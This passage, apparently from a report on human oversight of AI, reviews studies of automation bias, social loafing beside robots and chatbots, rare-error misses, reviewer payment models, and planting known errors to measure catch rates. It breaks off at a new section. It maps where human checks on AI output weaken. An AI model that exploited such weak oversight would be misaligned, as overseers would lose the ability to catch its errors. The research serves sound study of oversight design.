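The joystick results fit this account less well. If students looked at the gauges less to concentrate on the joystick task, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly, perhaps because they did not put the attention they saved to good use. They also rated the work as equally difficult with and without the aid.

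A student who follows a false prompt may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and trusted the aid more. To find out which, Skitka ran three studies with written scenarios that gave participants the evidence directly. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. The computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong, or the reverse, and the text stated how reliable each source was. Skitka scored the choices from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). The average was 0.04, almost exactly neutral, and the airplane and car scenarios showed no preference for the computer either.

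Skitka concluded that people commit these errors mainly because they don't look for other evidence. Later experiments found that the causes vary. Some people check only part of the evidence, others see the contradiction and dismiss it, and others look straight at it without registering it. Written scenarios can't reveal this last failure, because the text points out the contradiction.

The reactor study did find a different bias. Students tended to follow whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially when failing to act could release radiation. Some commission errors may therefore have little to do with trust in machines, because a person who acts on a false alarm may think a needless shutdown is better than risking a disaster.

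For code review, the scenario results suggest showing evidence next to the AI's recommendation, such as the output of a failing test beside the fix that was supposed to make it pass. This could help with commission errors, but not with bugs the AI never mentions, because there is no recommendation to put the evidence beside.

### A second human behind the same machine

Skitka's second study tested an obvious safeguard, adding another person. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 two-person crews. Everyone had the aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six false prompts. In the crews, a "pilot" did the joystick task and pressed all the buttons. A "co-pilot" helped monitor the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

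Crews and people working alone did not differ significantly in omission or commission errors. Participants overall averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version, reports the same.

With 48 crews, the study could have missed a small benefit, but probably not the full benefit of an independent second checker. If two people each miss 31% of unannounced events independently, both will miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six events. Given how much scores varied between participants, the study would very likely have detected a drop from 1.85 missed events to 0.6, but it could easily have failed to detect a drop half that size.

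Two explanations are possible, and the study doesn't show which is right. Each crew member may have watched less because the other was watching, as the Berlin pairs did. That effect would have to be large, because if their misses were independent, each would have to miss about 56% of events for the crew to miss 31%. Alternatively, the aid may have made their misses coincide. If both people relax whenever the aid announces nothing, they miss the same events. In the extreme case, each person still misses 31% of events and so does the crew, which means their misses are perfectly correlated.

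A second human who sees the same AI's output may add little protection against errors the AI misses. It might be better for one of the two to work without seeing that output. In the first study, students with the aid missed 41% of unannounced events, and students without it missed 3%. If a student with the aid had been paired with one without it, and their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 1% of these events. Neither of Skitka's studies tested this arrangement.

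These results may not generalise far. The participants were students with a few minutes of practice, and the co-pilots were busy with the arithmetic. According to the attention account, a busy second person is most likely to stop watching, so a co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more. However, second reviewers in real workplaces usually have other work too. The co-pilots also had no buttons of their own, so anything they noticed counted only if they told the pilot and the pilot responded in time.

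### Professional pilots

Experience doesn't seem to prevent these errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the aircraft's alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

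In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays and found that, when explaining their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. If reviewers do the same, their answers about whether they checked the evidence will overstate how much they checked. A log of which files and test results they opened would be safer to rely on.

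Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel version of the crew experiment with professional pilots. These crews also showed automation bias and false memories about the engine fire. Because no pilots flew alone in this study, it shows that two professionals can still make these errors together, but not whether they make fewer than one pilot would.

Mosier and colleagues also found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and it doesn't establish that feeling accountable caused the checking, since being careful may make pilots feel more accountable.

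### Training and prompts

Skitka's crew experiment tested two remedies. Showing half the participants the word "Verify" with every recommendation from the aid made no difference. Training had some effect, and the experiment compared three kinds. The first told participants that they could check the aid's recommendations, the second that they must, and the third also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids and described omission and commission errors.

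| Training | Average commission errors (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can verify recommendations | 3.84 |
| You must verify recommendations | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training, but participants who received it still followed more than two in five false prompts. Ordering people to verify was not reliably better than telling them they could. None of the training reduced omission errors.

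This difference makes sense if people have to notice that there is something to check. A false prompt at least gives them a reason to look at the gauges, but when the aid gives no prompt, they have to decide to look on their own. In code review, it is similarly easier to train people to question the AI's comments than to keep them reading the code it didn't comment on.

A hiring study gave somewhat similar results, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't make them less susceptible to the AI's errors, but showing them separate ratings of a candidate on several factors, instead of a single overall score, did help. Like Skitka's scenarios, this suggests that people judge a recommendation better when they have more information. It also suggests that telling people they are responsible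 is less effective than the remedy that worked for the Berlin pairs, where each person expected feedback on their own results.

### Teachers correcting an AI's grades

Most of these experiments are decades old, and their aids reacted to a few gauges. Today's AI systems also judge open-ended work, such as students' answers. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind a new experiment said that whether human oversight of AI works in schools "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

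*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each saw a student's exercise in their own subject with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. A list next to it marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The 5 was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly described the 5 as coming from a colleague or from an AI, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

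A teacher who accepted the 5 would be three points away from the fair grade. The average distances were:

| First grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5, should be 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (5, should be 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the grade came from an AI. The raw averages differ by about 14%. After adjusting for teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, the figure in their abstract. When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference.

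Much of the problem may be that people stick close to any first grade, whoever gave it. When the first grade came from a colleague (first column), teachers ended up 1.39 points away from the fair grade if it was harsh and almost two points away if it was lenient, even with a list of which answers were right. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points to the distance when the first grade was harsh. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because no group graded the exercise without seeing a first grade. For the same reason, it can't show whether teachers grade worse with an AI than without one, the comparison Skitka's first study made for cockpit aids.

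Goulas and colleagues explain the harsh result mainly by teachers' belief that the AI grader was competent, which accounts for about 73% of the label's effect in their statistical analysis. This explanation is less well supported than the effect itself. It requires teachers to consider the AI more competent than a human colleague, but the paper also reports that they rated human graders as more able in both the harsh and the lenient case. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice.

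The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, but small and not significant among the others. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the differences between groups are uncertain. Still, there is no sign that people who are comfortable with technology oversee it better.

The task was also artificial in that teachers graded one exercise in an online survey, with no real student affected. They knew which answers were right, so the experiment tested whether they would overrule a visibly wrong grade, not whether they could find a hidden error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) set out to test in a follow-up experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

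### When people trust the AI too little

In medicine, relying on an AI can prevent more mistakes than it causes. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. With an AI's help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The study attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, but those mistakes amount to less than two percentage points, compared with an accuracy gain of about nine.

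Experts can also give an AI's predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own readings, although two readings of the same image are likely to share some errors.

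These results may not conflict with the cockpit studies. A radiologist who has to assess an image will look at it whatever the AI predicts, whereas a student with a joystick can stop watching a gauge. Skitka's scenario studies also found no preference for the machine once people had both sources in front of them. So the danger of over-reliance may be greatest where the machine decides which items a human examines. Where a human examines every item anyway, training that only warns about the AI's mistakes could make people discount good advice even more.

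## Whether people loaf beside a machine as they do beside a person

A reviewer who reads code less carefully after an AI has checked it may be loafing because the AI shares the job, or complacent because the AI has rarely missed anything. Either can let the same bug through, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. Most of the evidence for telling loafing from complacency comes from people working with machines, and only some of it involves looking for errors.

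### Where the predictions differ

Loafing depends on sharing a task, so if people loaf beside a machine, they should check less once they learn that their work and the machine's count toward one result. They should check properly again if someone will look at their individual results, as Cymek's human pairs did in 2018. Measures of their effort, such as time spent searching, should also fall when they loaf.

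Complacency depends on the machine's record and on what else the person has to do. Checking should decline while the machine keeps being right and recover after the person notices a failure. Calling the machine a teammate or a tool in the instructions should make no difference.

| What changes | If people loaf | If people are complacent |
|---|---|---|
| The machine becomes a "teammate" with a shared result | They check less | No difference |
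| They expect feedback on their own results | They check more | Little difference |
| They have fewer other tasks | Little difference | They check more |
| The machine is nearly always right | They check less | They check less |

The last row can't separate the two explanations, because people also loaf beside a human partner who rarely makes mistakes. Feedback doesn't separate them cleanly either, because people who expect to be judged may look harder regardless of why they stopped looking. The best test is to change only the label and the shared result, since that leaves the machine unchanged.

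### A robot that missed five defects

Cymek and two colleagues ran the closest test of loafing in a human-machine checking team. In *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students inspected 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

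One group of students checked images for defects alone while Panda, an industrial robot arm, worked separately nearby. The other group double-checked Panda's work, seeing the same images with red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The arm only moved as if it were photographing boards, and the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. Each of four blocks had 80 images and 24 defects. The marks covered every defect in the first three blocks but only 19 in the last, which left five for the students to find.

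Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five defects (66%), while students working alone found 4.23 of the same five (85%). Yet the groups did not differ significantly in search time, area searched or reported effort. Both uncovered around 90% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last two.

The robot was still very useful. Alone, the robot caught 95% of defects and students caught about 80%. Together they caught about 94 of the 96 defects, or 98%, assuming students left the robot's correct marks in place. If students had searched as well with the robot as they did alone, the team would have caught 99%. The process loss was therefore only about one percentage point, but it more than doubled the average number of defects that both missed, from 0.8 to 1.7.

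### How strong the result is

The reported p-value of .029 makes the difference look more certain than it is. The test was one-sided, meaning that it tested only whether people did worse with the robot. This is defensible because the researchers had predicted that result, but a two-sided version gives about .06 or .07 (the paper's test statistic and effect size imply slightly different values). A t-test that allows for unequal spread, worked out from the published averages, gives about .03 two-sided. Whether the difference is statistically significant therefore depends on the choice of test. The drop may well be real, but its size could plausibly be anything from a tenth of a defect to almost two.

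The groups may also have differed from the start. Students signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration study" or a "visual-inspection study", and those titles might attract different people.

The finding that effort stayed the same has weaknesses too. The statistical comparisons of time and area left out the fourth block, the only one with defects that the robot missed. The sample was large enough to detect only large differences between the groups. The study could therefore have missed a modest drop in effort, or one that began late.

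An even bigger problem is that the two groups had different search tasks. Students working alone had 24 unmarked defects to find in every block. Students working after the robot spent about an hour on three blocks with nothing left to find, then had five defects to find in the last 80 images. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, whether or not they have a partner. The students working alone also got far more practice at finding defects themselves. A third group, working alone on boards with equally few defects, could have shown how much of the drop came from rarity.

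### Looking but not seeing

The researchers suspect that students working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this with two earlier findings. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some people opened all the information they needed to detect an automated assistant's error, missed the error anyway, and afterwards did not know what the information had shown. In a 2007 study of airline pilots by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's current mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

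A drop in attention could explain why detection fell while search time did not. But the experiment did not measure attention. The researchers inferred the drop from the missed defects, which the drop is supposed to explain. They suggest recording brain activity in future studies to measure mental engagement directly.

Lower attention would fit either explanation. A student might concentrate less because Panda shares responsibility for the result, or because an hour of perfect marks has made another defect seem unlikely. Lower attention would also limit what an employer can learn from activity logs, which can show that a reviewer opened a file but not that the reviewer took in its contents.

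### Changing the partner or the shared result

Onnasch, who also worked on the robot study, had earlier come closer to a clean test in *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020). Participants filled gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls beside either a human or a robot, once with separate results and once toward a shared total. They filled about the same number of bags and made about as many mistakes in every condition. They reported the least effort when they shared the task with the robot, although the 2023 study describes this only as a trend.

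The lack of a performance loss is weak evidence that people don't loaf beside robots, because participants in this experiment didn't measurably loaf beside a human either, though many other experiments have found that effect. Perhaps the bag count was too crude a measure, or the shared box did too little to make people feel part of a team. Participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human, which should make loafing beside it less likely.

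*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) varied how prominent a generative AI was in discussions between two people. The participant with stronger preferences reported less loafing when the interface presented the AI as a peer than in either other arrangement. The more flexible participant reported no significant difference. The paper gives p = .046 for the main comparison, but its reported test statistic corresponds to about .056. If the effect is real, it is evidence against the idea that people loaf because they see the machine as a teammate, and a prominent AI may feel more like an audience.

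Other experiments have found a clear drop in effort. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), people generally chose worse with an AI helper than alone, mainly because those whose task was framed in terms of losses put in much less effort with the helper. They still explored new options but did less to fine-tune their choices. Participants kept up their effort only when the task was framed in terms of gains and they knew the value of the best possible choice. Similarly, Harkins and Szymanski found that people stopped loafing when they had a standard for judging the group's performance. However, the paper suggests over-reliance on the helper as a possible cause, and the comparison with working alone can't distinguish over-reliance from loafing.

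### When "loafing" is only a name

Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) proposed the term "algorithmic loafing" in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* for following a machine's recommendations without thinking about them. In experiments with 239 people in a criminal justice setting, they tried to induce this behaviour by first showing participants repeated correct AI decisions. Those participants then performed poorly when the AI made a mistake. People who saw only explanations of the AI's decisions were better at overriding the wrong ones.

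Despite its name, this effect looks like complacency followed by automation bias. The researchers produced it by giving the machine a good record, and the resulting mistakes were commission errors. The effect would be evidence of social loafing if people had made more of these errors when they shared a result with the AI than when they used the same AI as a tool.

Questionnaires have a similar problem. Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, asked 102 people to judge car reviews with a chatbot's help. People who reported more loafing also gave the chatbot more responsibility for the outcome, with a strong correlation of 0.71. But the loafing scale included agreement that the assistant "facilitated the processing of the task", which someone could say without having reduced their effort. Nobody did the task without the chatbot,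 so the study can't show that people tried less hard with it.

That study does contain one hint of a difference between human and machine partners. People who rated themselves as conscientious reported much less loafing in teams generally (a correlation of −0.50), but conscientiousness was only weakly related to loafing beside the chatbot (−0.13, not significant). Perhaps conscientious people feel that slacking lets colleagues down but see no harm in leaving work to a chatbot. The difference in correlations could also arise because the two loafing scales used different questions.

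In two recent studies, AI had no uniform effect on loafing. The experiments in *Idle Minds* (2025) found that the effect varied with how present the AI felt to people and how confident they were in their own knowledge. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) observed seven groups of four people who brainstormed and evaluated ideas with a chatbot. Some left work to it, but most used it to extend their own ideas. The sample is too small to estimate how common either behaviour is in oversight teams.

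### Accountability and rewards

If people loaf beside machines, holding them individually accountable should reduce the loafing, but the evidence is mixed. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as accountable showed less automation bias in a simulated cockpit. In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant benefit from making professional pilots accountable.

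Later work is more encouraging. In a thesis on accountability, Wilkins cites two experiments in which accountability improved performance with automation. One is a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. In the other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable.

Even if rewarding accuracy consistently helped, that would not prove that people had been loafing. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could consult an AI whose advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more often. The reward made people more careful even though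 the AI was an adviser and they had no teammate to leave the work to.

Skitka's first study for NASA also measured a feeling of shared responsibility. Among students with the automated aid, those who agreed more strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44). Loafing could explain this, but students answered after the flights, and someone who had stopped watching the gauges for another reason might have agreed with the statement too. Students with and without the aid also reported equal effort, as in the robot study.

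### Blame when the partner is an AI

Experiments on blame have found that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate is an AI than when it is another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that processed loan applications and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not reveal which member was at fault. The first member was a human, either the participant or another employee, and the second was an AI or a human colleague. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to the first member.

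| Mistake | Who the first human was | Responsibility with an AI partner | Responsibility with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client information (study 2) | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Filing error (study 2) | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Irresponsible lending (study 3) | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
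| Discrimination (study 4) | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, participants assigned 7 to 13 points more responsibility to a human paired with an AI than to one paired with another human, even when they were rating themselves. Part of the difference comes from participants being more willing to shift blame to a human colleague than to an AI. When paired with a human, they put less than half the responsibility on themselves each time.

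Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as less free to choose its actions. In the second study, this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Neither feeling threatened by AI at work nor doubting that the AI had a mind explained it. The researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

These studies did not test whether expecting blame makes people work harder, which would lead them to loaf less beside an AI than beside a colleague. Participants assigned blame for an error they already knew about and did not check any loans themselves. By contrast, a reviewer has to decide whether to keep reading without knowing whether there is an error to find. Nyilasy and colleagues list the lack of behavioural measures as a limitation. In the robot study, both groups said they felt responsible for the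 task, but students working after the robot apparently still missed more defects.

Feeling less responsible can also be realistic. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) concludes that users may be right to feel that they contribute little when a system is far better than they are. Managers may overestimate the users' contribution and blame them for failures even when the users were right to trust the system. In the robot study, the students accounted for only about 3 of the 94 defects that the team caught. But even an accurate sense of contributing little could lead people to miss serious errors.

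### Choosing a remedy

To separate loafing from complacency, an experiment would have to give everyone the same images and the same robot marks, with the same number of defects left unmarked. The researchers could tell half the participants that the marks came from a teammate who shared their score, and the other half that they came from a software tool. Within each half, some people would expect feedback on their own results and others would not. To have a good chance of detecting a drop between two of these groups as large as the one in the robot study, each group would need about 30 people, or about 120 for a drop half that size. Neither the robot study nor the cotton-ball experiment gave participants individual feedback, the remedy that worked best for human pairs.

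Until someone runs such an experiment, a team that addresses only one cause may waste its effort. Calling the AI a tool instead of a teammate might reduce loafing but would not reduce complacency. Giving reviewers fewer other tasks might reduce complacency but would not give a loafer more reason to read. If the main problem is that errors are rare, neither change would help much.

Individual feedback is a reasonable choice under any of these explanations, as long as it covers the errors people miss and not just how much work they do. The students in the robot study uncovered nearly all of every board, so they would have done well on a report of how much they had searched. A report on the defects they had missed would have given loafers a reason to try harder and shown complacent students that the robot could fail.

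## Why better AI can weaken human checking

An accurate AI, like an accurate first inspector, leaves few errors for the next checker to find. The remaining errors also tend to be harder. Suppose 80 of 100 bugs are easy and 20 are hard. A human working alone catches 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. An AI that catches 95% of the easy bugs and 50% of the hard ones leaves four easy bugs and ten hard ones. A human who reads as carefully as before catches 7.6 of those 14 on average. The human's catch rate has dropped from 80% to 54%, but this is not a process loss, because the human would have missed the same bugs working separately. A process loss occurs if the human also reads less carefully because there is so little to find.

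### Rare targets are easier to miss

Most of the evidence on rare targets comes from people who searched images without a machine or partner. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated baggage scans. Cutting the share of scans that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that misses have risen from about 10% to 30–40% in later experiments.

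Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although these figures don't show how many of the misses are due to targets being rare.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they would report one (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations), but they could tell targets from other items about as well as when targets were common. A reviewer who hasn't seen a real bug for weeks might decide that an odd-looking line is probably fine. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which can indicate publication bias. Inattention may also play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind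 wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most such misses to mind wandering.

Feedback, which helped the pairs in Berlin, can make the prevalence effect worse. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Ordinary reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect on them. Feedback after a whole block of images had no reliable effect, so a monthly report on missed errors might avoid the problem, but the evidence comes from a single publication.

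### How total misses can fall anyway

If half of 1,000 items contain an error and the human misses 10% of the errors, 50 get through. If only 1% contain an error and the human misses 40% of the errors, four get through, because the number of errors fell fiftyfold while the miss rate rose only fourfold.

The same arithmetic applies to a human who checks an AI's work. In these invented examples, the AI handles 1,000 items and the human looks for its mistakes:

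| AI's mistakes | Human's catch rate | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

In the first row, 2% of items end up wrong. An AI that makes mistakes on fewer than 2% of items will do better than that even if nobody checks it. Smaller improvements are riskier. If the AI makes half as many mistakes but the human's catch rate falls below 60%, more items end up wrong than in the first row.

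A falling catch rate can still do harm when total misses go down. In the third row, a manager who assumes the human still catches 80% of the ten mistakes will expect two to get through, but five do. A company may also respond to a better AI by giving it more work. If the AI handles 5,000 items instead of 1,000, 25 mistakes will get through at the same rates, more than the original 20.

Over longer periods, people may also lose the skill to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn from the AI's failures and forget when they are not engaged. The rarer the failures, the more cases people must work on themselves to stay competent. For radiology, the model's estimate is more than nine cases in ten. That estimate assumes people learn only from failures, but reading a scan unaided is presumably good practice even when the AI would have got it right. *The Institutional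 Window* also considers a version in which people learn something from checking correct output. The problem remains as long as they learn less from this than from dealing with a failure.

### What it costs to pay for inspection

Rare errors also give people less financial reason to look. Suppose an employer pays a reviewer only for errors found. Inspecting an item is worthwhile for the reviewer if

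bonus × error rate × chance of detection ≥ cost of effort

If checking an item costs the reviewer $1 in effort and has an 80% chance of catching an error, the bonus per error caught must be at least $12.50 when 10% of items are wrong and $1,250 when 0.1% are. But the employer pays the larger bonus a hundredth as often, so the expected cost is $1 per item in both cases.

The cost does grow if the employer pays for correct results without knowing whether the AI or the reviewer made them correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analysed this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). A reviewer who accepts the AI's output without checking it gets paid whenever the AI is right. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reward for a correct result must still be $1,250 to make inspection worthwhile for the reviewer, but the employer now pays it on almost every item. The expected cost per item rises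 from $12.25 at a 10% error rate to $1,249.75 at 0.1%.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general model. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e, which costs c(e), and corrects a wrong output with probability q(e), so that

final accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer can't observe effort and can't pay less than zero. Reviewers know p and q, and care only about their pay and the cost of effort. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least a constant divided by p, so it grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

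Yin and colleagues also prove that no payment rule based only on final accuracy can avoid this, even if it uses spot checks or compares reviewers with each other. However, the minimum payment they derive for such rules may grow much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p for people who are indifferent to risk. Cutting the error rate p from 10% to 0.1% multiplies 1/p by 100 but its logarithm only by three. The proof doesn't show that a practical scheme could get close to that minimum.

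An employer who can see the AI's original output can instead pay only for genuine corrections. This brings the expected cost back to $1 per item, at least if reviewers don't mind risk. But at an error rate of 0.1%, each inspection gives the reviewer a 1-in-1,250 chance of earning $1,250, and many people would want better odds before putting in the effort. Someone must also verify each correction, or reviewers could earn bonuses by reporting bugs that don't exist.

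Without such a scheme, employers may give up worthwhile checks. At an error rate of 0.1%, an inspection that takes $1 of effort is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than $1,250. But an employer who must pay $1,250 for each correct item would want inspections only if a missed error cost more than about $1.6 million. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon's analysis implies that a rational company might delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already shown, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that an employer who wants human effort may choose to invest less in an AI's reliability.

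These results come from mathematical models, not observations of reviewers. The models leave out professional pride and the wish to look competent, and these motives may be why the Berlin participants checked more when they expected individual feedback. But Bastani and Cachon's advice does not depend on exact payments. They recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know what to check.

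### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, reports the best-known experiment on whether better AI makes people less careful. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications solely on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

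Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with an AI that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, or with no AI. Recruiters who had an AI learned its accuracy from the instructions and practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and opened more of its sections than those with the 85% AI. They were also slightly more accurate. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out these accuracy rates from the paper's regression results:

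| AI | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate | 85% | 74.4% |

The one-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. It became significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The instructions also described the better AI in warmer language, so recruiters may have responded to the wording instead of the accuracy figures.

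Popular accounts have overstated the result. Both imperfect AIs improved recruiters' accuracy on average, but Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

"Falling asleep" also can't explain why recruiters with the better AI scored almost 11 points below the AI itself. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time, so these recruiters must often have overruled the AI when it was right. Collins concludes that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That conclusion doesn't directly apply to error checking, because a recruiter, like a forecaster, has to give one answer.

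Dell'Acqua also built a model in which a more precise AI can reduce joint accuracy. It assumes that people who make an effort always get the right answer, so a useless machine leads to perfect decisions because nobody relies on it. Dell'Acqua notes that a more realistic assumption would weaken this result but preserve the tension between AI quality and effort. By contrast, in Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), better AI always helps people who judge its ability correctly and can hurt only those who overrate it. The models differ partly because Qi and Wang count the total number of successful projects. A person who checks each project less can complete more of them, and Dell'Acqua's measure does not count that gain.

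Later evidence also points to people relying on AI too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that the radiologists studied by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gained nothing on average from an AI that alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could sometimes help radiologists more if it used information they didn't already have. This is a stronger reason to accept a weaker AI than the hope that its mistakes will keep people alert.

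### Planting errors

An organisation can plant known errors in the work that people check, instead of making the AI worse. Many countries require something similar in airport security. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of guns or explosives into X-ray scans of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was fake, and those whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must attend extra training. Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring. Becker and colleagues think it may also help screeners find real threats, but they don't consider this established.

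Experiments show that planted targets can help people find rare real ones. Students searched for letters among similar shapes, and each real target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one experiment with 32 students, adding displays with planted targets throughout the session raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. This cut misses by about a quarter, with no significant increase in false alarms. Another experiment suggested that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback that accompanied them.

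Planted errors also solve the payment problem in theory. Yin and colleagues propose making the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of items and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of items contain a planted error, the reviewer in the earlier example needs a bonus of $25, since 0.05 × 80% × $25 = $1. The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. In simulations of two data-labelling projects, the method cut the budget needed for a given precision by 70–80%, but the reviewers were also simulated and behaved as the model assumed.

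Planted errors let an organisation measure its catch rate, because it knows how many it planted. If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 80%. If they also find 30 real errors, there were probably about 40 in total, of which they missed ten. Without planted errors, a team whose AI is wrong on 0.1% of items would need to review about 200,000 items to encounter 200 errors, and still wouldn't know about the errors everyone missed.

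Monthly scores for individual reviewers are imprecise. Someone who catches 15 of 20 planted errors in a month could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so a manager should be slow to punish one bad month.

### When plants differ from real errors

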